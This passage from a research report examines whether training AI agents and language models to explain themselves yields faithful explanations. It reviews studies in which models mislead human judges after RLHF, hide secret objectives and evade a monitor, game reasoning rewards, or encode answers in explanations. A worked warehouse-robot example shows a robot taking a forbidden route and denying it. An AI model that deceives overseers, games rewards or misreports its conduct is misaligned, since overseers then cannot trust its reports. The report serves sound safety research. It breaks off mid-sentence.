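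In a second experiment, 53 participants watched three robots that behaved identically. One rationalized its moves, one announced them ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot highest, and one participant said it felt like a friend. Since the robots' behaviour was the same, the difference in ranking came only from what they said or displayed. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied the explainer's inputs to produce different styles of rationale. The same move can therefore come with different explanations even when the player's reasons haven't changed.

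### Looking where the controller looks

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), from Berkeley, was an early attempt to connect the explanation to the decision. Its controller predicts acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. The controller divides each image into 240 regions and uses attention, a set of weights adding up to 1, to control how much each region contributes to the prediction. A region with a weight near zero has almost no influence through attention on the driving.

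The researchers compared three explainers, all of which also received the controller's predicted commands. The strongly aligned explainer works directly from the image features that the controller's attention selected. The weakly aligned explainer has its own attention, with a penalty, again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows as its attention departs from the controller's. The rationalizing explainer has its own attention and no penalty. In one clip, the controller attended to the car ahead. The aligned explainers wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalizing one wrote that the vehicle was turning right.

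Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and froze it before training the explainer, so the explanation loss never changed the driving. Their written objective suggests joint training because it adds the driving, alignment and explanation losses into a single sum. They call the explanations introspective, but in this report's terms they come from a separate translator.

Explanation did influence the controller in another way, though. The controller's loss included a term that favoured attention maps concentrated on a few regions, because these are easier to interpret. Strengthening this term improved the weakly aligned explanations but made the driving worse. At the setting the researchers chose for their human evaluation, the average error in acceleration was 2.68 m/s², compared with 2.29 without the term. An agent that is frozen while the explainer is trained can therefore already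 perform worse because it was trained to be easier to explain.

The evidence that alignment helped is modest. Weakly aligned explanations scored 64 to 70 on an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations, and rationalizations scored 62. Three judges also rated explanations for 250 clips. At least two of the three accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations, so weak alignment led rationalization by five clips. Both tests also measure how plausible an explanation is. The annotators who wrote the reference explanations watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors, so they were guessing at a human driver's reasons, and the controller's behavior may have had other causes.

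Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, tried to remove the guesses that do not fit. Their system answers questions about pictures and is not an agent, but the method would carry over. They froze the answering network and used gradients to estimate how much each object in the picture contributed to its answer. They did the same for each human explanation, and kept the explanation as a training example only if the two patterns were similar:

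S = cos(*g*_answer, *g*_explanation)

Here each *g* is a list with one contribution per object, and S approaches 1 when the answer and the explanation depend on the same objects. If the network answered "surfing" because of the surfer, the filter would reject an explanation that depends mainly on the waves. About 30% of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects that mattered, either because they gave the wrong reason or because the explainer had not learned to connect the words with the objects. An explainer trained on the 15,000 remaining examples matched human explanations slightly better than one trained on 15,000 random examples.

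The filter can only select from reasons that people offered. If the warehouse robot avoids aisle 4 because of a reflection that no annotator would think to mention, the filter has no sentence about the reflection to keep.

### One model that drives and speaks

Newer driving systems often produce language and actions in the same network. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a move from language models that interpret the scene to models that reason and act. Two systems from the self-driving company Wayve show this change. LINGO-1, which Wayve announced in 2023 through Business Wire, learned from expert drivers who commented aloud as they drove. It can answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?", but it does not control the car. In LINGO-2, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision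 model turns camera images into tokens, and a language model combines these with the speed and the route to produce both a trajectory and a commentary. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* calls LINGO-2 the first model of its type tested on public roads. These are company claims about a product, and they do not establish that the commentary is faithful.

Using one network for both language and driving does not ensure that the two agree. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *SimLingo* that a model's answers about a scene can be inconsistent with its behaviour unless training aligns language with actions.

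*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, measured this problem in a driving model of the same name. The model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then predicts the car's path for about the next six seconds. Unlike the explainers above, it writes its reasoning before choosing the action, and the action depends on that reasoning. In the earlier table's terms, the policy reads the explanation.

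Its first explanation training is joint training in a strict sense. The model learns to predict the reasoning and the path as one sequence of tokens, and the loss for an observation *o*, reasoning *R* and action sequence *a* splits into two:

−log π(*R*, *a* | *o*) = −log π(*R* | *o*) − log π(*a* | *o*, *R*)

The first term on the right is an explanation loss and the second is a driving loss. λ is 1, and both terms use the same weights. *Alpamayo-R1* uses a stop-gradient for the opposite purpose to the one in the warehouse example. A separate decoder produces the smooth path that the car follows, and the stop-gradient keeps the decoder's loss from changing the language network. The explanation loss can still change the weights that the driving depends on.

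NVIDIA prepared its reference reasons more carefully than earlier projects did. Annotators first marked possible causes using only the two seconds of video before a decision. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the decision from a fixed list and wrote a reason that used only the causes they had marked. This kept them from explaining a manoeuvre by something that happened after it. People labelled roughly a tenth of the 700,000 video segments, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure. Even so, the reasons describe why a human driver probably acted, and the model learns to give similar reasons for its own actions.

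Training on these reasons improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was off by 0.868 metres on average, compared with 0.994 for a version that learned only paths. The car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference within the margin of error. The reasoning takes about 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the system needs for each decision.

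### Rewarding the reasons

After imitation training, *Alpamayo-R1* still invented causes that were not in the scene, and its driving sometimes contradicted its reasoning. In one example, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the predicted path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- For reasoning quality, a large language model compares the reasoning with the reference and grades it from 0 to 5.
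- For consistency, a program extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text and checks it against the predicted path. The reward is 1 if they agree in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- For the path itself, the reward favours staying close to the human driver's path and penalises collisions and jerky motion.

The training program samples several attempts at the same scene, adds up the rewards for each, and makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that score above the group's average. The results below come from a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model.

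| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Training with only the reasoning reward raised the grade by almost half, but the reasoning became a worse guide to what the car would do. An overseer who read only the explanations would have concluded that the system had improved. The mismatch may be partly because rewarding an explanation also reinforces whatever driving came with it, as in the warehouse example. This result is a measured example of approval pressure on an agent that acts, with a language model as the overseer.

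Adding the consistency reward solved much of the problem, partly by changing how the car drove. The path error fell by 9%, and the car in the stop-sign example now completed the manoeuvre that its text described. Passengers would probably welcome this, but it makes it harder to tell what the agent would have done without this training, because the training can make the words and actions agree by adjusting either one.

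The consistency score also does not measure whether the text gives the real cause of a manoeuvre. If the car stops for a red light but the stated reason is a pedestrian, the manoeuvres match and the reward is 1. The reasoning grade might reveal the error, but only through comparison with a reference that describes a human driver. Because training optimised both scores, they probably make the final model look somewhat better than it is.

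### Learning to explain can change what an agent learns

The driving gains in *Alpamayo-R1* suggest that explanations can be useful training signals even if nobody reads them. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), by Lampinen and colleagues, is the main earlier study of this effect in reinforcement learning. In that study, explanations helped agents learn how things relate to and cause each other, which reward alone often fails to teach.

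The joint objective may explain how this could happen. Suppose that in training, a yellow warning sign stands beside every wet patch in the warehouse. A robot can earn full reward by avoiding yellow signs, so its task loss doesn't favour detecting the wet floor itself. If it must also predict the sentence "going around because the floor is wet here, although the sign has fallen over" in a few scenes where a wet patch has no standing sign, the explanation loss pushes the shared weights to represent whether the floor is wet. The actor can then use that information too.

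A stop-gradient would remove this benefit along with the risk. Without one, the explanations no longer describe the agent that task training alone would have produced. They may also be unfaithful to the new agent, which could learn better features from predicting explanations and still give a false account of a particular choice.

### Language models that report on themselves

Language models already produce text, so developers can train them to report on themselves without adding a head. They can also measure some of a model's reasons directly and use the measurements in place of human commentary. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for simple classification tasks. For each word *w* in a text *x*, they calculated how much the probability of the model's answer *ŷ* fell when they blanked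 the word out:

I(*w* | *x*) = p(*ŷ* | *x*) − p(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*)

Suppose a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative with probability 0.95, and the probability drops to 0.40 without "hate". The influence of "hate" is 0.55, and if no other word has more influence, "hate" becomes the reference answer for which word mattered most. Doi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones to keep the models from losing other skills. Only the words of the explanation counted towards the loss. Accuracy on the classification tasks did not change significantly.

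To test faithfulness, the researchers blanked out the word that the model had named as important and checked whether its answer changed. For the smaller of two models, on a sentiment task, the answer changed for 12% of explanations before training and 30% after. Training on one style of explanation also improved others. For example, a model trained to name the important word became better at rewriting a sentence to flip its own answer. But the gains were uneven, and on a news task the smaller model's score for naming words fell from 25% to 20%. The scores are low partly because the test is strict. Removing one word often isn't enough to change an answer, so even the reference answers passed only about a third of the time on the sentiment task.

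The same idea would suit the warehouse robot. The simulated replays that showed why it avoided aisle 4 could also supply reference sentences for the explanation head, but only about causes that the developers thought to vary.

Other work concerns whether a model will report misconduct that it has reason to hide. OpenAI's confessions method, introduced in December 2025, rewards a model's report on its own conduct separately from its answer. *Alpamayo-R1*, by contrast, combines the rewards for the explanation and the action into one total. With separate rewards, a model can admit a fault without losing reward for its answer. But the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training on confessions could still change how the model answers.

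*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes self-report fine-tuning, a method that uses 770 short conversations and no reward. In each conversation, a user asks a school-level factual question and the model gives a right or wrong answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

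The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one, the model organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked it a fixed set of questions. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The fine-tuned version almost always did, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 0 to 0.98. This score combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true.

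Getting the details of the objective was harder. Depending on the task, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, compared with none before the fine-tuning. When the instructions also gave the model an innocent cover story, the results held up on three of the four tasks. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives, perhaps because some objectives, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, were not obviously harmful.

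Li and colleagues tested what makes training on admitting errors about school subjects have this effect. When they trained the model only to admit wrong answers already in the conversation, and not to produce them, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any task. They suggest that learning to give false answers first makes the model less truthful, so training it to admit them has more to correct. In another test, they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to label its answers by the facts mostly removed the effect, while training it to label them by what it apparently believed restored much of it. This matters for any system that learns from human reference explanations, because a correct reference can still teach a model to say something other than what it believes.

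The training made the model more honest about its conduct but did not improve the conduct. The model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and evaded an automated monitor just as well. It also became less likely to follow the system's instructions when they conflicted with a user's request, doing so 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, so some of the apparent honesty may be disobedience, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

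They also tried leaving the agent unchanged and using the fine-tuned copy only to answer questions about the original's transcripts. Detection declined slightly, the copy revealed fewer details, and cover stories now misled it. The copy could do the job because the hidden objective was written in the instructions, so it only had to disclose what it had read, not discover something about its own latent states. Li and colleagues caution that objectives acquired in training may behave differently, and that a model may be unable to put them into words. The warehouse robot has no written instructions, so any habit it has of avoiding aisle 4 would be an objective acquired in training.

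## When does joint training reward explanations that please the overseer?

To train an agent to explain itself, developers have to score its explanations, and the easiest score to collect is a rating from the people who read them. If that rating feeds back into training, the agent can get more reward by giving explanations the overseer likes, whether or not they are true. How much more depends on what else the developers reward, as a small calculation illustrates.

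### A forbidden shortcut

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A warehouse robot can reach the packing station by an approved route, which earns a reward of 0.8, or by a faster but forbidden route through a pedestrian zone, which earns 1.0. The overseer does not watch the robot and only reads its explanations. If the robot admits to taking the forbidden route, the overseer rates the explanation badly, which subtracts 0.5 from the robot's reward. The robot therefore earns the most by taking the forbidden route and denying it (1.0), less by taking the approved route (0.8), and the least by taking the forbidden route and admitting it (0.5).

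Suppose that early in training the robot takes the forbidden route and reports it truthfully, for a reward of 0.5. Switching to the approved route would raise the reward by 0.3, but switching to a false report would raise it by 0.5. Training therefore favours the false report, even though the overseer had a sensible reason to dislike the forbidden route. In this example, a lie is just a false sentence that training has made more likely, and the robot need not want to deceive anyone.

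Random checks can make the lie less profitable. Suppose the overseer compares the explanation with the robot's location log on a fraction *p* of trips and subtracts a fine *F* whenever the two disagree. The lie then earns 1.0 − *pF* on average, which is less than the approved route earns only if

*pF* > 0.2

If the overseer checks one trip in ten, the fine has to exceed 2, which is twice the most that the robot can earn on a trip. With a fine of 1, the overseer has to check more than a fifth of trips. Checks and fines at these levels deter the robot from taking the forbidden route, but a robot that had already taken it would still do better to deny it unless *pF* exceeded 0.5. Checks like these also work only for claims that the overseer can compare with a log, such as where the robot went, and not for claims about why it went there.

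The developers could pay for accuracy instead. Suppose that every true report earns 0.3, whatever it contains, and that admissions no longer cost anything.

| What the robot does | Reward when admissions cost 0.5 | Reward when accuracy earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the approved route and reports it | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Takes the forbidden route and denies it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Takes the forbidden route and admits it | 0.5 | 1.3 |

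The robot now takes the forbidden route and admits it. Every true report earns the accuracy reward, so the forbidden route still scores 0.2 more than the approved one. Honest reports and good conduct therefore need separate incentives. To keep the robot out of the pedestrian zone, the developers need a penalty of more than 0.2 for entering it, preferably triggered by something other than the robot's report, such as a sensor at the edge of the zone. If they base the penalty on the robot's admissions, admitting will again reduce its reward.

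The better the overseer can detect false reports, the more reward the robot can lose by admitting the truth before lying becomes more profitable. In the table, the overseer can always detect them. Suppose the overseer checks only a fraction *p* of trips and gives the 0.3 on trust for the rest. A lie then earns 1.3 − 0.3*p* on average, compared with 1.3 for an admission, so honesty earns slightly more even when checks are rare. But if an admission also reduces the robot's reward by *c*, honesty earns more only when *c* is less than 0.3*p*. With checks on one trip in ten, any reduction above 0.03 makes the lie more profitable again.

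### Conditions for approval pressure

The false denial earns reward because the overseer scores explanations by how acceptable they sound. It would gain nothing if the overseer instead scored every explanation by checking it against the location log. Training on ratings is enough to distort explanations. A separate translator trained this way would also learn to write what raters like, even if the agent it described were frozen.

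When the overseer's rating of the explanations is part of the robot's reward, it can distort the driving as well, because the robot can earn more reward by driving in ways that are easy to justify. If the rating trains only the explanation head, the explanations may still make the driving sound better than it was, but driving differently earns the robot no extra reward.

With shared weights, the raters' preference for explanations that mention workers rather than reflections could also lead the encoder to represent workers in more detail and reflections in less, as long as this barely worsens the driving. An outside translator that read the latent states afterwards would then also recover less information about reflections. Joint training could therefore weaken the evidence an overseer might use to check the explanations.

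Approval pressure is strongest when ratings decide the score, the score enters the agent's reward, and the same weights produce the words and the actions. A stop-gradient removes only the last condition. The reasoning reward in the driving model Alpamayo-R1, where a language model did the rating, came close to meeting all three conditions. The model's reasoning earned better grades but became a worse guide to the car's path. Nobody appears to have varied the conditions one at a time in an agent like the warehouse robot. The other evidence comes from language models and classifiers, and each experiment bears on only some of the conditions.

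### Approval without correctness

The clearest measurements of how training on human ratings affects a model come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for making language models helpful. Developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to imitate those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

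Wen and colleagues used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the replies of two chatbots.

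They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments, and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and earned more when they were right. The judges did not know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
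|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward model built from similar arguments, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also examined questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges' verdicts could only shift because of a change in how convincing the answers were. With the same reward model, judges accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model argued for wrong answers by selecting or inventing favourable evidence and by building consistent arguments on false claims.

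The programming result shows that factual scoring can also fail if the checks cover too little. The reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their judges typically wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. The trained model learned to write programs that passed the judges' tests but were partly wrong. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. If the warehouse developers checked explanations only against the location log, they could likewise expect true statements about position and unreliable ones about everything else.

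Looking inside the model did not help much either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected when another model was writing flawed code because of a hidden trigger researchers had trained into it. On the errors that ordinary RLHF had made more convincing, the probe did no better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately planted deception may therefore miss deception that results from training for approval.

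These are small models by current standards, and judges with more time would have made fewer mistakes. The arguments also defend an answer without claiming to report how the model reached it, so the study measured the gap between approval and correctness, not between approval and faithfulness. The gap between approval and faithfulness is probably harder to close, since nobody can look up a model's reasons the way the judges could look up the passage.

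### Explanations that carry the answer in code

Explanations can also go wrong under joint training when no human rates them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that, like the invented film-review classifier, pair a selector with a predictor. The selector picks parts of the input to serve as the explanation, and the predictor sees only those parts. Training both networks together for accuracy seems reasonable, because a selection that lets the predictor answer correctly should contain the evidence for that answer.

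One such system, L2X, learned to classify images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixels. When Jethani and colleagues let the selector pass on only one pixel, the predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector, which sees the whole image, had recognised the digit and used the pixel's position as a code for it. For example, it might pick one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The predictor had learned the code because the two were trained together.

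Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best solution under a common version of the training objective. If the image determines the digit, the image has at least as many pixels as there are possible answers, and the objective penalises each selected pixel, then the optimal selector never picks more than one. An image with 784 pixels has more than enough to assign a different pixel to each of the 10 digits. More training or a better optimiser would make the problem worse, because it would bring the system closer to this solution.

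To detect the code, they trained a separate evaluator on images with each pixel hidden at random with probability one half. The evaluator learned to predict digits from the visible pixels but never saw the selector's choices, so it could not learn the code. It was 11.4% accurate on the single pixels L2X selected, hardly better than guessing. Training a fresh predictor on the selector's own outputs, a common way to test explanations, would not have exposed the problem, because the predictor could learn the code from the examples.

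The remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way as the evaluator and lets only the selector adapt. Its accuracy on the digits was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. Jethani and colleagues also built a version with the same optimisation method but joint training, which scored 92.8% and 56.9%. The two versions look almost equally good if only the system's own accuracy is measured. On chest X-rays, the evaluator was 52 to 54% accurate on a two-way diagnosis, close to chance, when given the jointly trained systems' explanations. Two radiologists ranked the explanations for 50 X-rays and placed REAL-X first almost every time.

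Joint training can also produce explanations that omit the fact that decided which evidence mattered. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. If a troponin test is abnormal, which indicates heart injury, a heart scan will best predict the outcome, but if the test is normal, a chest X-ray might be more informative. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The type of image is enough for the predictor to apply the right rule, so the explanation doesn't need to include troponin. In artificial datasets with this structure, the jointly trained systems included the deciding feature in only 24 to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did. A robot that switched to shorter routes when its battery ran low could similarly explain its routes by corridor width without mentioning the battery.

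In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues (2019) had found a similar collapse, which they call degeneration, in systems that explain a verdict on a text by highlighting words. In their example, a system highlights the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. These highlights are short and predict the verdict perfectly, but they don't explain it.

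Yu and colleagues tested how well the words a system left out of its highlights could predict the verdict. If the highlights contain the real evidence, the remaining words should predict it poorly. The researchers trained systems on reviews of how a beer looks, with about eight highlighted words per review. One version first worked out the verdict and then used it to choose the highlights. The highlighted words predicted the verdict 87.0% of the time, as well as the full text did, but the words left out predicted it 85.8% of the time. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the omitted words. An explanation head is in a similar position, because it too works from a state that already determines the action.

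The researchers then added a third network to predict the verdict from the words left out, and rewarded the highlighter for making this difficult. The highlights now predicted the verdict 85.3% of the time, and the remaining words predicted it 73.6% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but a predictor given no words would have scored 51.3%, so the highlights still left out much of the evidence.

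Neither study involved an agent, and both examined highlights rather than sentences, which offer even more room for a code. Suppose the warehouse developers trained the explanation head together with a second network and scored the head by whether that network could predict the robot's route from the text. "Keeping clear of a worker" could become the signal for turning left, whether or not a worker was there. The explanation would score very well but mislead an overseer who took it literally.

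Freezing the agent does not remove this risk if the explainer still trains alongside its reader, which is why natural language autoencoders need safeguards. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, trained an explainer to pick words from a text so that a simple reader could predict a fixed classifier's output. To keep the pair from settling on a trivial code, they barred the explainer from choosing common words such as "the", gradually reduced how often it received the classifier's output to 20% of the time, and used a reader too simple to decode a complicated code. They also rewarded the explainer for predicting the classifier's internal state, to tie its choices to how the classifier had reached its output.

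### Paying for accuracy

Penalising bad explanations may not solve these problems, because researchers have found that penalising a language model's written reasoning can change the text without changing the behaviour. The 0.5 penalty for admissions in the warehouse example has this effect. Approaches that reward the explanation for accuracy, and try to keep that reward separate from the task reward, look more promising.

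OpenAI's confessions method rewards the report separately, so it corresponds to the accuracy column in the table. Its scoring still depends on a judge that can recognise a false confession. The example also predicts that honest reporting will not improve conduct by itself. This matches Li and colleagues' self-report experiments, in which the model admitted its hidden objectives but pursued them about as often as before.

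A judge has trouble recognising a false claim about a model's reasons, so Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (July 2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, test what influences the answer instead of relying on a judge's opinion. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with an insertion, either an arbitrary word or somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". If the answer changes, the insertion must have influenced it. The model then receives the altered question and its own answer, and writes 16 explanations. A program searches each explanation for the insertion. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. As in Alpamayo-R1, training compares the 16 explanations with one another.

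The model writes its explanation after giving its answer, and the loss applies only to the explanation's text, so the model gets no reward for hiding an influence or resisting it. The reward resembles the 0.3 for accuracy, except that the overseer can check every case. The researchers balanced the training data so that half of the insertions had changed the answer. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would therefore be rewarded only half the time.

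Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between influence and mention. The correlation is 1 if a model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answer and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to influence. They trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and tested them on unused questions from the training datasets and on two new datasets.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
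|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

If a model mentions about half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means that whether it mentions an insertion matches whether the insertion influenced it in about 83% of cases. This is a large gain for a model that started near chance, and the training took about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card. The improvement carried over to new datasets for opinions, strongly for Qwen and weakly for Llama, but mostly disappeared for random words. Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve results on the other. The paper reports one modest exception, a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, but its text and results table are inconsistent about which kind of insertion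 the model had trained on.

In a second experiment, Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this on familiar data, but their written explanations still failed to mention the influences they could now detect. Developers who want explanations to mention these influences apparently have to train the explanations directly.

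The program counts a mention whenever the inserted word appears, even if the explanation does not name it as a reason. In one published example, the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into an answer option, which changed Llama's answer. The trained model explained that the person in the question would not worry about being organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned full reward, although a reader would not guess from it that the word had changed the answer. Training also made explanations shorter, particularly when they did not mention the insertion, which gives an overseer less information.

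Cheah and colleagues used the untrained model to label which insertions were influential, and did not update these labels. They acknowledge that the trained model's answers may have drifted towards the old labels, so some of the gain may come from changed behaviour rather than better disclosure. They did not measure whether the models became worse at the tasks. Restricting the loss to the explanation does not rule out either effect, because the same weights also produce the answers.

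For the warehouse robot, developers could use simulated replays to give the explanation head this reward for mentioning the wet floor only when the wet floor changed what the robot did. The training might not help with causes that the developers never varied, because the language models generalized poorly from one kind of insertion to another.

### Where joint training does no harm

Madsen and colleagues describe the optimisation of models for faithful explanations as an emerging approach in its own right, and in some experiments sharing weights has made explanations more faithful. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, explain a classifier's prediction by a short list of training examples that count for or against it. An explanation model tries to reproduce the prediction from these examples, using the classifier's own measure of how similar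 they are to the new input. Their objective has three parts:

L = L_task + λ · L_disagreement + η · (number of examples used)

The disagreement term compares the explanation model's output with the classifier's own prediction, not with the correct label or a person's opinion. Minimising it rewards the classifier for behaving in a way that a few examples can reproduce, but not for looking good to an overseer.

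Iwata and Yoshikawa compared joint training with fitting the explanation to a frozen classifier on four small datasets, the largest with 2,310 examples. The frozen classifiers were accurate, but short explanations often didn't match their predictions. Jointly trained classifiers were about as accurate, and their explanations matched their predictions much more often. When the researchers used the explanation model itself to make the predictions, the two always matched, but accuracy was low if only a few examples were allowed.

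This is an advantage over leaving the model frozen, but agreement on the predicted class is a weak form of faithfulness, since two models can predict the same class for different reasons. As with other joint training, the classifier became easier to explain partly because training changed it.

Treviso and Martins argue more generally for building the explainer into the model, because an explanation is more likely to be faithful if the mechanism that produces it can also influence the decision. The one-pixel explanations show the limit of this argument, because that pixel completely determined the predictor's answer but did not show why the image was a 3. Madsen and colleagues raise a related objection to attention weights. The layers underneath can mix information from several words into one vector, so a high weight on a word's vector does not prove that the word itself mattered.

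For the warehouse robot, joint training would be fairly safe if the developers scored explanations against simulator facts or the robot's behaviour in replays, kept that score out of the driving reward, and used a reader that had not trained with the explanation head. The shared weights could then help the robot detect wet floors without training rewarding it for misreporting them. Ratings also do less damage when the agent cannot gain from misconduct. If the forbidden route earned a reward of 0.7 rather than 1.0, the approved route would earn the most whatever the robot said about the forbidden one. But developers usually cannot rule out a forbidden shortcut that earns more, and finding such shortcuts is one reason they want explanations.

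## Does an agent have better access to its own states than an outside model?

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the models they describe. This is convenient, and it may also make their explanations more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If so, the warehouse developers lose some accuracy when they use an unrelated translator for the robot's latent states.

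### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier version of this comparison on behaviour. They asked a language model about an answer it had not yet written, such as what the answer's second character would be. They fine-tuned the model on 30,000 such examples about itself, and a second model on the same facts about the first. Both models then predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks.

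Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. After the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although this training included no questions about GPT-4o.

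Binder and colleagues suspect that models predict their own behavior through self-simulation, in which the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Their advantage over outside models also disappeared on a question that matters more to an overseer, whether a user's hints or doubts would sway the model. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time.

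A model might predict itself better than other models can, even without special access to its own states, because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity in a study of 21 open models. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. Some of the models differed only in their random starting weights. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of such a closely matched model, and none of the correlations exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on word prediction, gave the same result.

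The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage only after fine-tuning, and Song, Mahowald and Hu did no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model and its near-twin on the same facts about the model could challenge either study's conclusion. If the twin then predicts the model as well as the model predicts itself, similarity explains the advantage in *Looking Inward*. If the model predicts itself clearly better, the negative result from Song, Mahowald and Hu holds only for models without this fine-tuning.

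### Explaining what happens inside

Li, Guo and colleagues moved the comparison from behaviour to internal computation. They trained explainers to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- **Feature descriptions.** A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to stand for one thing. The explainer receives the direction as a vector and describes the inputs that activate it. For a direction that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good answer is "city names".
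- **Activation patching.** The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", but replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint. The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

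The reference answers come from an outside procedure *T*. For patching and ablation, the researchers simply ran the experiment on the target. For features, they used published labels from an automated tool. Write *M* for the target, *q* for a question and *ω* for the explainer's weights. The loss is

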